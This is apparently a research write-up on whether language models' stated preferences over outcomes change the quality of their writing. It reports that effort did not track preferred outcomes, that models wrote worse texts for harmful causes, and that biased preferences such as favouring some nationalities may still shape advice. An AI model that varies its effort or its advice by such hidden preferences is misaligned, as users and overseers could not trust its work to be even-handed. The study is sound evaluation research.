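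The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The researchers took that outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three AI judges compared the two texts without knowing which outcome the model had been offered.

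If the fitted utilities acted as incentives, models should have written better texts for the outcomes they preferred. The judges chose the texts written for preferred outcomes in 51.2% of the comparisons that produced a winner (95% confidence interval 48.7–53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 model-task combinations showed a reliable improvement.

Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

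| Comparison | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best against no urging | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no stated cause | 40.5% |

Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several simple explanations. A larger utility gap between the two outcomes didn't increase the win rate. Direct urging had easily beaten the ordinary prompt, so the models could write better essays, but the preferred outcomes did not improve on that prompt. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference.

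They conclude that a model can rank outcomes coherently without those preferences motivating its work. They therefore think an alarming preference in a questionnaire, such as valuing some nationalities above others, is not necessarily a safety concern. They add that other preferences or settings might give a different result, and that they didn't test the latest frontier models because of the cost.

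#### Is effort a good test?

One could reply that effort is a poor measure of preference for a language model. A choice question puts two outcomes side by side, but a model writing an essay never sees a careful and a careless version to choose between. It may have learned to improve its work when asked, but not to do so in order to get something else. Direct urging is such a request, and among other effects, it lengthened the failure reports by about 66 words on average. Its success shows that the judges could detect better work, but it doesn't show that an incentive could produce it.

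The result for harmful causes weakens this reply. The models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful, although nobody had asked them to, so a consequence mentioned in the prompt can affect quality. But safety training had probably taught the models to avoid these causes, so the worse texts may have been a mild form of refusal rather than a calculation about how the sponsor would spend the money.

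Another possible explanation is that a model doubts any sponsor exists, or thinks extra care would hardly change its chance of winning. If care raises that chance by 5 percentage points, an outcome with a utility of 10 adds only 0.5 to the value of working harder. The weighted sum would then predict a small effect, but one that still grows with the outcome's utility, and Zhou and Ackerman found no such trend.

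Earlier work by Slama and colleagues, which they summarise, suggests that preferences carry over to only some kinds of behaviour. Models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. This would make the safety conclusion too reassuring for some uses. A model that won't write a better essay to save people of a favoured nationality might still favour them when it advises a charity or allocates medical supplies.

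A fairer test of the weighted sum would remove differences in effort. An agent could choose between two equally easy ways to finish a job, each with a different side effect described in an ordinary file that it reads. If its fitted utility for one side effect is 2 points higher than for the other, at a precision of 1, it should choose the route with that side effect 88% of the time. If it understood the side effects but chose each route equally often, the utilities would describe little beyond how it answers questions.
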